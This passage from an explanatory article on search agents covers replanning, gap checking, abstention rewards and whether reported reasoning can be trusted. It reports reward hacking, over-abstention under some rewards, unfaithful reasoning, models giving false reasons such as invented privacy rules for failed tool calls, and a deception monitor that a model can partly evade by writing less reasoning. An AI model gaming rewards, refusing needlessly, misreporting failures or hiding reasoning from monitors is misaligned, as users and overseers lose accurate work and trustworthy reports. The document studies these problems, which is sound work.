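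In another test, the agents had only functions that couldn't solve the problem. Llama 3.3 70B often gave up before using all its turns, but Qwen generally kept going. When a solution existed, successful runs were shorter than unsuccessful ones.

### Rewording a search

Rewording a query may not change the results much. Many search tools convert the query and the passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. "Who directed *Parasite*?" and "*Parasite* film director" mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to return the same passages.

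In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried giving the agent more control over its searches. Their system, LogicalRAG, accepts exact conditions, such as requiring a page to contain "Parasite" and "director" but not "biology". If no page meets them, the search returns nothing, and the agent can then relax a condition or conclude that the fact may be missing.

Researchers compared LogicalRAG with an agent that combined keyword and embedding search, using 400 questions from each of three datasets. After they removed the supporting passages, the average refusal rate was 76.7% with the combined search and 82.8% with LogicalRAG. Wrong answers were 12.8% with the combined search and 8.3% with LogicalRAG, while correct answers given despite the missing evidence were 10.5% and 9.0%. So about three quarters of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers.

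Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to searches that fail visibly. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits Chandradevan and colleagues' finding that agents abstained far more often when a search returned an empty list than when it returned irrelevant passages.

LogicalRAG's exact search was about as accurate as the combined search on ordinary questions when the agent searched all of Wikipedia. An automatic judge marked 71.7% of answers correct with LogicalRAG and 71.6% with the combined search. But on a smaller collection for MuSiQue, LogicalRAG scored 59.5% and the combined search scored 66.2%. LogicalRAG also did worse when a small model wrote the queries.

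An empty search result may only reflect the query's wording, so the agent should try other spellings of a name like "Bong Joon-ho" before it concludes that the fact is missing.

### Repairing the plan with REAP

If rewording doesn't help, the plan itself may need to change. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REAP*, describe a system that decides after every search whether to continue with its plan or repair it. For the *Parasite* question, it would work as follows:

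1. A model writes a plan. Step 1 is "Who directed *Parasite*?" and step 2 is "When was the person from step 1 born?" The plan records that step 2 depends on step 1.
2. The system searches for step 1 and retrieves five passages. A model writes down what they establish, quotes the supporting text, explains its reasoning and grades the result as a direct answer, a partial clue or a failure.
3. If the result is a direct answer, the system fills in the plan. Step 2 becomes "When was Bong Joon-ho born?" If the film had two directors, the system would create a separate branch for each.
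4. If the result is a partial clue or a failure, a model called the Re-Planner decides whether it is good enough for the next step. A passage that gives only the surname "Bong" might be, because the system can search for "Bong, director of *Parasite*".
5. If the result isn't good enough, the Re-Planner chooses between a small repair and a large one. It rewords the query if the query was the problem. If the whole approach was wrong, it removes that branch and writes new steps, such as finding out who collected the film's award.
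6. The cycle repeats for at most five rounds. A model then writes the final answer from the list of facts.

The grade therefore only partly determines the repair. It separates routine updates from difficult cases, which the Re-Planner then assesses further. About 85% of steps were routine, and a model with 1 billion parameters could handle these fairly well.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, REAP achieved F1 scores of 68.0 on HotpotQA and 38.3 on MuSiQue. The best competing system, R1-Searcher, scored 63.4 and 33.8. F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer.

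Removing the Re-Planner lowered F1 by about 3 points on average: 3.1 on HotpotQA, 1.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 4.1 on MuSiQue and 3.6 on Bamboogle. Removing either the checks on each fact or the use of partial clues also lowered F1 by about 3 points on average. So replanning seems to help, but no more than reading the evidence carefully does. Bamboogle had 125 questions and the other three test sets had 500 each, so differences this small are uncertain.

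These scores also don't show how REAP behaves when no repair works. It still writes an answer after the last round, and the scoring gives no credit for abstaining. Accepting a partial clue can avoid a pointless search, but it can also add an unsupported link to the list of facts.

### Matching each gap to a repair with StepGap

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, use a more specific diagnosis. Their checker looks for three kinds of gap, each with its own repair:

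- A contradicted claim conflicts with the evidence or addresses the wrong question. The agent should retract it.
- Irrelevant evidence is about the wrong entity. The agent should search again.
- A missing bridge means that the evidence is about the right entity but doesn't establish the claim. The agent should search for the connection.

The checker examines each step in up to five stages. GPT-4.1-mini handles stages A to C. Stages D and E use a smaller model trained only to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

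| Stage | What the checker asks | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the step concern the right entity and relation? | If not, contradicted claim |
| B | If the step concludes that the answer is unknown, is that justified? | If not, contradicted claim |
| C | Is the retrieved text about the right entity, and does it contain a relevant quote? | If it is about the wrong entity, irrelevant evidence |
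| D | Does the quote support the claim? | Contradicted claim if it conflicts, missing bridge if it leaves the claim open |
| E | If a final answer has no quote, does text from an earlier search support it? | If not, irrelevant evidence |

Suppose an agent claims that Bong directed *Parasite* but has found only a passage about his birth. The passage is about the right person and doesn't contradict the claim, so stage D should report a missing bridge. The agent would then search for text that connects Bong with the film.

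StepGap's label "missing bridge" can also apply when the agent has the bridge entity but lacks the last fact. One question with this label asks where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The evidence names the designer, Domenico Trezzini, but doesn't give his place of death.

#### Why flagging everything scores well

Ji and colleagues tested the checker on 181 hand-labeled steps from 82 questions. They again used F1 to measure how well it found gaps. Here, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that have a gap) and recall (the share of real gaps that the checker flags). StepGap scored 72.0, compared with 70.1 for a checker that used a language model at every stage. The 95% intervals overlap almost entirely (65.6 to 77.8 and 63.5 to 76.2), so there is no clear difference.

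They also calculated F1 for whole questions, counting a success if the checker flagged any step of a wrong answer. Two poor checkers that flagged most steps got 91.4 on this measure, well above StepGap's 81.2. The agent had answered 69 of the 82 questions wrongly, or 84%. A checker that flags everything therefore has 100% recall and 84% precision:

2 × 1 × 0.84 / (1 + 0.84) ≈ 0.91.

Ji and colleagues recommend using F1 for individual steps instead, but it has the same weakness. About 59% of the steps had gaps, so a checker that flagged every step would score 2 × 0.59 / 1.59, or about 74%, slightly more than StepGap. A fairer measure averages the accuracy on steps with gaps and the accuracy on steps without them, which gives 50% to a checker that flags everything. The paper reports averages of 60.6% for StepGap and 44.4% for the language-model checker, but its precision and recall figures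 give about 65% for both.

Only nine of the 181 steps were missing bridges, and the annotators agreed much less about these than about the other types. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about how well StepGap detects missing bridges, the gap that matters most here.

#### Using the checker as a reward

A checker can also help train an agent. Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it leads to a higher reward. The agent received 1 point if its final answer exactly matched the reference, plus smaller rewards or penalties at each step. It gained 0.20 for a step without a gap, but lost 0.10 for irrelevant evidence and 0.05 for a missing bridge. After either of those gaps, it gained 0.10 for a new search, lost 0.05 for nearly repeating an earlier query, and lost 0.15 for ignoring the gap.

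The model received a small bonus of 0.05 when the checker found a contradicted claim, and another 0.15 for retracting it. Penalizing contradicted claims instead taught the model to write vaguer claims that were harder to check.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of exactly right answers rose from 32.1% to 35.4%, averaged over three training runs. A simpler reward that didn't distinguish between types of gap gave 31.0%, so distinguishing them seems to help. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the full reward lowered the score from 28.1% to 25.4%. The reward sizes had been chosen for Qwen, so the method may need tuning for each model. The training software also identified retractions partly by phrases such as "wait" and "I was wrong", which a model could learn to write without correcting itself.

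### Asking a person

Searching can't settle what a user means or prefers. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for such information. They started with 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks that strong models could usually solve, then made three to five necessary details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told what "quick" means.

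The agents had a tool for asking questions. A language model compared each question with the list of 1,131 gaps and supplied the missing detail if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise, it replied "irrelevant question". The table shows how often each agent completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, had to ask | Software, all details given | Software, had to ask |
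|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude resolved 62% of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent resolves each of four gaps with probability 0.62, it resolves all four in a single attempt only about 15% of the time, and in at least one of three independent attempts about 38% of the time. So Claude could have asked for most of what it needed and still had a low pass rate. The GPT models asked for much less, resolving 15% and 23% of the gaps in the database tasks.

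Asking about everything isn't a good solution either. Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves). An agent that asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%, even if it resolves 80% of the gaps. Claude scored 62.0% on database tasks but 28.2% on software tasks, where most of its questions were irrelevant.

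Agents usually had to start work before they could see what was missing. When Claude could read only the task description and couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 63% to 11%. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps.

In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to follow the task's requirements, it recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking a question. Training may help. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B for relevant questions and penalized irrelevant ones, which improved both its questions and its success rate. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although each test had only 30 tasks.

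In the benchmark, the missing information is something only a person could supply. For the *Parasite* question, it makes sense to ask the user which film they mean, but not who directed it, since someone who asks for the director's birth year may not know his name.

### Drifting to a different question

An agent that changes its plan can complete every step and still answer the wrong question. Suppose it is asked for the birth year of the director of *Parasite*, can't find the director, and looks instead for the person who collected the film's award. If that person was a producer, the agent may report the producer's birth year as the director's, even though every search result was accurate.

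The substitution is safe only if the new steps must lead to the same person. They probably would with an award for best director, but not with one for best film.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem called goal drift, in which an agent pursues a temporary subgoal instead of its overall goal. For example, it might keep collecting facts about a person after it has everything it needs to answer.

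Drift can also begin with a badly written query. *Plan Before Search* (2026) gives the example of finding the club that the 2007 winner of the Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. An agent without a plan put both years into one query. The search returned pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards, and the agent settled on Lionel Messi, who had won both. An agent that wrote out the two sub-questions in advance could search for the 2007 winner first.

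Later checks don't always catch the mistake. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs in which an early wrong candidate survived several checks. If the agent has settled on Messi, checking which club he played for in 2012 will only confirm a fact about the wrong player.

Drift is hard to measure automatically. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) measured the distance in meaning between an agent's first and last search queries, which increased for all three agents tested when the user's request was extremely vague. But a large distance isn't always bad, because "*Parasite* director" and "Bong Joon-ho birth year" are different queries in the same correct chain. A better check compares each new plan with the original question.

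One simple way to keep an agent from drifting away from the question is to repeat it whenever the agent replans. The replanning prompt in *APEx* (2026) does this, and it also instructs the model to identify exactly where the last attempt failed and not to repeat earlier searches. The prompt forbids factual statements in the new plan, which should make it harder for a guess to enter the plan as an instruction. StepGap's stage A also guards against drift by checking whether a step has changed the entity, changed the relation or replaced a whole with one of its parts.

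### Deciding when to stop

Most of these systems limit the number of attempts. REAP allows five rounds, LogicalRAG eight searches and ToolMaze 25 steps. A limit caps how much computation a system uses, but it doesn't determine whether another search is worthwhile or what the agent should do when it has no attempts left.

A better rule would estimate the chance that the next search succeeds. Let *q* be the initial probability that the source contains the fact, and *s* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *n* independent failures, the probability that the source contains the fact is

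q(1 − s)ⁿ / [q(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − q].

With made-up values of *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, the chance that the fact is there to find falls from 80% to 33% after three failed searches and 11% after five. Multiplying by *s*, the chance that a search finds the fact if it is there, gives the chance that the next search succeeds, which is 17% after three failures and 6% after five. If finding the fact is worth ten times the resources a search uses, the agent should search a fourth time but not a sixth.

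The calculation assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the fact. Five rewordings that return the same passages provide almost no more evidence than one search that the fact is missing. A stopping rule should therefore count only attempts that differ in their results or source, and keep a separate count for each missing fact. Otherwise, an agent can use up its whole budget on one wrong candidate, as happened with William Cooper Nell's marriage.

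The rule also needs a standard for accepting an answer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes a checking agent that put too much weight on certainty when deciding whether to accept an answer. Such an agent can keep a search going long after the evidence is good enough. Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold is one way to set the standard in advance.

When the agent reaches the limit without meeting that standard, it needs a way to report which fact is missing and what it tried. Software may have to enforce the limit, since Zhang and colleagues' agents kept searching after repeatedly judging the results useless.

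## How training rewards affect guessing and abstaining

Search-R1 almost never abstained in Chandradevan and colleagues' test, even when the search tool refused every query. This is probably because of how Jin and colleagues trained it.

In this version of reinforcement learning, the model tries a question several times, searching as it goes, and software scores each attempt. Training then makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely. This process repeats over thousands of questions. Training adjusts the likelihood of only the words the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the retrieved passages.

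Search-R1's reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt permits any number of searches but doesn't mention that the answer might be impossible to find. "I don't know" always earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing.

One of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question:

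advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose eight attempts produce two right answers, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six attempts gets −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect on training. Training therefore makes "I don't know" less likely whenever another attempt succeeds, and never makes it more likely.

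### Abstention before and after training

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained in *ReSearch* (2025) with a reward based on word overlap with the reference answer and on output format. They told both models to reply "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 multi-hop questions, the trained model answered 51.25% correctly, compared with 41.25% for the original, and 45% wrongly, compared with 40%. It replied "I don't know" to only 3.65%, compared with 18.75%, which is apparently three questions instead of 15. The trained model therefore gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones.

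That isn't obviously a bad trade, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the training prompt didn't include the instruction to admit ignorance. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It hid the passage containing the answer, along with any related passages that revealed it, and told agents they could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3% to 14% across training runs after 100 steps with Search-R1's reward. In another experiment, the training prompt explicitly permitted abstention, and the abstention rate still ended at 1.4%.

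The effect also appears outside search. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information. In the paper's example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built on.

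Those two models learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the 24% doesn't directly measure the effect of a reward. Tülu 3, an open model, is a better test because its developers released a version after each stage of training. The early stages mostly improved abstention, except when the question's context lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made abstention worse.

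Longer reasoning didn't help much either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of math problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers.

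All of these models are old or small, and the companies behind current frontier models rarely publish their rewards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 seldom abstained when Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool refused, as you would expect from models trained only on correctness, but they could also answer many of those questions from memory. GPT-5 handled the bad evidence in Itai and colleagues' test well, so training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to destroy its ability to abstain.

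### Rewarding "I don't know" when every attempt fails

Rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" is meant to discourage guessing, but the model can earn that reward without searching. When Liu and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model 0.5 points for each such reply, it abstained on 53.1% of questions and its accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 45.1% when training rewarded only correct answers.

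Their method, BAPO, adds a reward for abstaining only if every attempt in a group has failed. The total reward is

R = R_correct + R_IDK

R_correct is the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the reference, or −1 if the output has the wrong format. R_IDK is 0.5 if the model replied "I don't know" and no attempt in the group has an R_correct above 0. Otherwise it is 0. (Liu and colleagues describe the overlap as character-level, which would give some credit to almost any wrong name. The examples below count wrong answers as 0.)

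This condition wasn't enough. The 3-billion-parameter model still abstained on 35.2% of questions, because early in training it failed at many questions that it could have learned to answer. BAPO therefore also suspends the reward while the model is still exploring, in two ways:

- In the first stage of training, the reward is off unless "I don't know" falls below 5% of replies. The second stage begins when accuracy on a separate set of questions has stopped improving for five steps.
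- In the second stage, the reward is off for any question on which at least half of the attempts give different answers. Liu and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the model is still trying out solutions.

In the second stage, if a group contains neither a right answer nor an "I don't know", the model makes up to two more rounds of eight attempts.

Take three possible groups of eight attempts at the *Parasite* question in the second stage:

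| Answers | Reward for "I don't know" | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 twice, four wrong years, "I don't know" twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1963 three times, 1970 twice, "I don't know" three times | 0.5 | +1.29 |
| Five different wrong years, "I don't know" three times | 0 | 0 |

In the second group, the average reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the wrong years get −0.77. The model becomes less likely to guess and more likely to abstain. In the third group, all the rewards are 0, so nothing changes.

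The 5% floor in the first stage matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model still produces. Without the floor, the model stopped saying "I don't know" during the first stage and never started again.

#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions and tested it on 725 questions from four multi-hop datasets. The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and precision (the share of answered questions that the model got right).

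| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| ReSearch | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Prompt allowing "I don't know", no training | 39.1% | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| Imitation of right answers and justified abstentions | 21.7% | 18.8% | 59.5% |
| Correctness reward only | 51.7% | 48.4% | 0% |
| BAPO | 50.5% | 35.9% | 13.6% |

Compared with training on correctness alone, BAPO reduced wrong answers by about 12 percentage points and right answers by about one. The drop in right answers is too small to distinguish from chance with this many questions. Even with five attempts, the model trained on correctness alone failed 76.7% of the questions that BAPO's model declined, so most of the abstentions were on questions that were hard for this kind of model.

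One question asks where the director of *Winds of the Pampas* was born. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness noted that its search results didn't mention the film. After a second search, which didn't mention it either, the model wrote that the results showed Ralph Pappier to be the director, and answered with his birthplace, Shanghai. This is a clear case of hallucinated bridging. The BAPO version replied "I don't know". (The reference answer is "Italian", which isn't a place, so even a correct answer might have counted as wrong.)

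### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, vary the size of the reward instead. Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often a model trained only on correctness answers each question correctly. If this success rate is *p*, the base reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where *p* counts as at least 0.05 and γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.04 points on a question with an 80% success rate and 0.28 on one with a 20% success rate. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that knew its chances should answer the first question and abstain on the second. The break-even point is a success rate of about 25%, or 50% with γ = 1. A second term lowers the reward if the model is abstaining more than expected, and raises it if the model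 is abstaining less.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the three standard datasets that supplied most of BAPO's questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to search by imitating 5,000 successful runs of a stronger model.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
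| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

At the milder setting, AWA-RL's share of right answers was 4.1 points higher than the fixed reward's, and its share of wrong answers was about the same. At the stricter setting, both shares were higher than the fixed reward's, right answers by two points and wrong answers by nearly two, so AWA-RL isn't clearly better there.

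A fixed reward did far more damage when the model hadn't first learned to search. Paying just 0.05 points for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of questions. Yang and colleagues' analysis of GRPO probably helps to explain this. Suppose every attempt in a group of *G* fails, and *k* of them are abstentions that earn slightly more than the wrong answers. Each abstention then has an advantage of

√((G − k) / k)

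however small the difference in reward is. With three abstentions in eight attempts, the advantage is +1.29 whether abstaining earns 0.5 or 0.05. As the model abstains more, more groups contain no right answer, and these push it further towards abstaining.

The same cancellation occurs in BAPO. Its reward for abstaining appears only in groups where every attempt failed, so the reward's size, 0.5, makes almost no difference, and its effect depends almost entirely on the rules for when it applies. Yang and colleagues avoid the cancellation by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation. When they kept the division, the model abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

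AWA-RL did poorly in an outside test by Yang and colleagues. They ran Zhang and colleagues' released model on questions whose evidence they had hidden, and it explicitly refused none of the 507 questions in one set. But in 59.6% of these runs, the agent was still asking for another search when it reached the limit of four. Zhang and colleagues had trained it with up to 20 turns, so the test is weak evidence of what it would do with time to finish. It also refused at most 1.1% of ordinary questions in Yang and colleagues' setup, compared with 19.2% in the original paper, which suggests that the learned behavior depends heavily on the setup.

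### Rewards that depend on memory and search

Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, sort training questions by whether the model answers at least 60% of attempts correctly without searching and whether the retrieved passages score at least 0.5 for quality. The model should combine its own knowledge with the passages if both are good, use the good one if only one is, and refuse if neither is.

A model learns little about how to make this choice from a reward at the end of an attempt. Feng and colleagues therefore run the same model with hints about which case applies, and train the version without hints to reproduce that reasoning word by word. They also reward right answers and suitable behavior, and penalize refusing when either source is good.

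The main measure is the unreliability rate, which is 1 minus the sum of the F1 score and the refusal rate. Compared with an earlier method that used the same four cases but only rewards, this rate fell from 57.99% to 41.18% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.32% to 47.60% for a 3-billion-parameter one. However, a model that refused every question would have an unreliability rate of 0%, the best possible. The published averages don't separate answers from refusals, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more questions.

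### Which model is more reliable?

BAPO's own reliability score has a different problem. If ρ is the share of "I don't know" replies, the score is

reliability = (1 − ρ) × precision + ρ × accuracy.

Accuracy equals precision times the share of questions answered, or (1 − ρ) × precision. The formula therefore simplifies to

reliability = accuracy × (1 + ρ).

Liu and colleagues used their comparison of models before and after correctness training to argue that such training harms reliability. Applied to that comparison, their score gives the opposite result. It is 41.25 × 1.1875 ≈ 49.0 before training and about 53.2 after, even though the trained model abstains less and gives more wrong answers. Other measures disagree about the same two models:

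| Measure | Before training | After training | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO's reliability score | 49.0 | 53.2 | After |
| AWA-RL's score, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy | 45.5 | 52.2 | After |
| Share of wrong answers | 40% | 45% | Before |
| Average points, losing 3 for a wrong answer | −0.79 | −0.84 | Before |

BAPO's score is higher for the trained model because, at these accuracies, a right answer adds two to three times as much to it as an "I don't know", so eight additional right answers outweigh twelve lost abstentions. The trained model is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2 points, a judgment that the score's formula leaves implicit.

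It also gives a weak model less credit for abstaining than a strong one, although the weak model has more reason to abstain. Changing one answer in a hundred from wrong to "I don't know" adds 0.6 points to the score of a model with 60% accuracy, but only 0.2 points for a model with 20% accuracy.

BAPO's main result doesn't depend on this score, because the counts of right and wrong answers also favor it over correctness training. But the score does affect whether full BAPO ranks above the flat reward. With the flat reward, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 30.6% right and 16.3% wrong answers, compared with 44.8% and 38.4% for full BAPO. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.64, the flat-reward model, which Liu and colleagues describe as exploiting its reward, is better. Someone who wants as many questions answered as possible would still choose BAPO.

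### Teaching the limits of knowledge or of evidence

A more basic objection is that these rewards teach a model which questions it tends to get right, not whether the evidence supports its answer. Suppose the passage naming *Parasite*'s director is missing, but the model can still supply Bong Joon-ho's name from its training. Some of its attempts will give his birth year, 1969, so BAPO rewards those attempts and gives no reward for "I don't know". If both passages are present but the model keeps failing to connect them, BAPO may reward "I don't know" even though the evidence is sufficient, which teaches the model to abstain too often.

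*REIN* (2026), which uses a similar reward, acknowledges that a boundary estimated from a group of attempts depends on the current model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings, so it doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge. Liu and colleagues reply that accuracy stops rising after about 32 attempts, so repeated failure reflects a real limit. That answers the concern that the failures are bad luck, but the limit could still be in memory, searching or reasoning.

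Two findings suggest that correctness rewards teach agents little about judging whether they have enough evidence. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained only on its final answers searched more and more after it had enough evidence, until about half of its searches were redundant. Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was hidden than when it was available. This result partly reflects poor searching, since an agent that never finds an available passage has good reason to abstain. Neither team ran its test on BAPO.

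The objection is more serious for some uses than others. KbSD deliberately trains the model to rely on its memory when search results are poor, which suits a casual question but not an audit.

Some rewards depend on evidence. Ji and colleagues' StepGap rewards individual steps that the evidence supports. AWA-RL has a separate reward for citing documents that cover every hop. This reward has more weight than the one for the answer, but it doesn't determine the reward for abstaining.

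Yang and colleagues go further and change the evidence during training. Their agent practices on versions of the collection with the answer's source intact, hidden or rewritten, or with added passages that repeat a true or false answer. It earns:

- 1 point for a right answer after retrieving the source, or for abstaining when the source is hidden
- 0.25 points for a right answer without retrieving an available source
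- 0 points for abstaining when the source is available
- −0.1 points for anything else, including an answer recalled from memory when the source is hidden

Under these rewards, an agent that has retrieved the source should answer if its chance of being right is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the source is available but the agent hasn't retrieved it, the threshold is 0.1/0.35, or about 29%.

The results are mixed. After training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 52.5% of questions when the source was hidden and 25.0% when it was intact, a much larger gap than in the other models. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% and 27.8%, a gap no larger than in some models without this training. The Llama result comes from a single training run.

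Reducing the reward for answering without the source also made no visible difference to abstention. When Yang and colleagues raised it to a full point, Qwen abstained on 39.6% of the questions with hidden sources, the same as in the matching run with the smaller reward. Removing the penalty for wrong answers cut the rate to 20.6%. This was still far higher than the rate after ordinary correctness training, probably because the agent was still trained on questions where abstaining was the right answer.

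## Whether the reported steps can be trusted

Training can reward a model for admitting that it failed, but a user still has to decide whether to believe what the model reports. Four properties of a reported answer are easy to confuse:

- The answer is true.
- Each step has support in what the system retrieved (faithfulness to evidence).
- The stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer (faithfulness of reasoning).
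- The account of what failed is accurate.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold, as in these versions of the *Parasite* question:

| What fails | What happened | What the system reports |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The birth-year passage mistakenly gives 1970 | "1970", with a quote from each passage |
| Support | No passage names the director, and the model recalls Bong from memory | "1969. My search didn't find the director, so I relied on memory" |
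| Reasoning | The model picks the only birth year in the text | "1969. The first passage names Bong and the second gives his birth year" |
| Account of failure | The first search times out, and a second one finds both passages | "1969", with both quotes and a note that a privacy rule blocked the first search |

In the second row, the system reaches the correct year through the director, Bong, whose name it did not find in any passage. It discloses this, so the step isn't hallucinated bridging. If it had claimed to find the name in a passage, its stated reasoning and its account of the failed search would also be false.

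The four properties need different checks. Truth must be checked against an outside source, support against the retrieved passages, and the account of failure against the tool log. Faithfulness of reasoning is the hardest to check, because neither the passages nor the log records what happened inside the model.

### Stated reasoning

Researchers usually test stated reasoning by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers 1969, and the user asks again but adds "I think it was 1963". If the model switches to 1963 without mentioning the user's remark in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

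*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the general problem that information from the question can reach the answer through the written steps or bypass them. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture of the two routes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Dallas example.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models' explanations can omit what drove an answer, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests. In one, researchers cut short or paraphrased Claude models' written reasoning, or inserted mistakes into it. A later study found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only hints in which the user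 suggests an answer.

A planted hint tests only one influence, which the researchers chose in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that appears without a planted hint. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give an argument for each. In other cases, the reasoning contains no false statement but leaves out so much that a reader couldn't predict what the model will do.

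Reading the reasoning can still expose false reports. The GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, describes a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for deception. In a sample of real conversations, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% from GPT-5. On OpenAI's test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. But the monitor relies heavily on what the model writes, so it could easily miss deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

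This limitation matters more for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning, and can write much less of it when told about a monitor. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside unrelated text.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that it may be able to complete tasks about ten times longer this way than before. A model that can connect *Parasite* to 1969 without writing out the steps doesn't need them, so any steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.

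Stated reasoning is therefore most useful when it counts against the answer. If a model writes "no passage names the director, so I'll assume it's Bong", the user has good reason to distrust a final report that presents Bong as found. Similarly, the reasoning of Roig's agents showed that they had switched companies. A tidy derivation is weaker evidence for an answer, because a model could write the same one after skipping the hop.

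### Blaming a rule for a broken tool

A model may correctly report that it has no answer but give a false reason. In Singh's test with empty and malformed tool responses, one of 396 replies under a neutral prompt cited a restriction that did not exist. When Singh added an instruction to prioritize privacy and data security and not to share restricted information, 15 of 380 replies (3.9%) did so.

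Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. When asked for a patient's allergy history, one model replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from accessing the records. In fact, it had called the tool and received no usable data. None of the cases involved financial or inventory tools, so the model probably cites a privacy rule when the subject makes one plausible.

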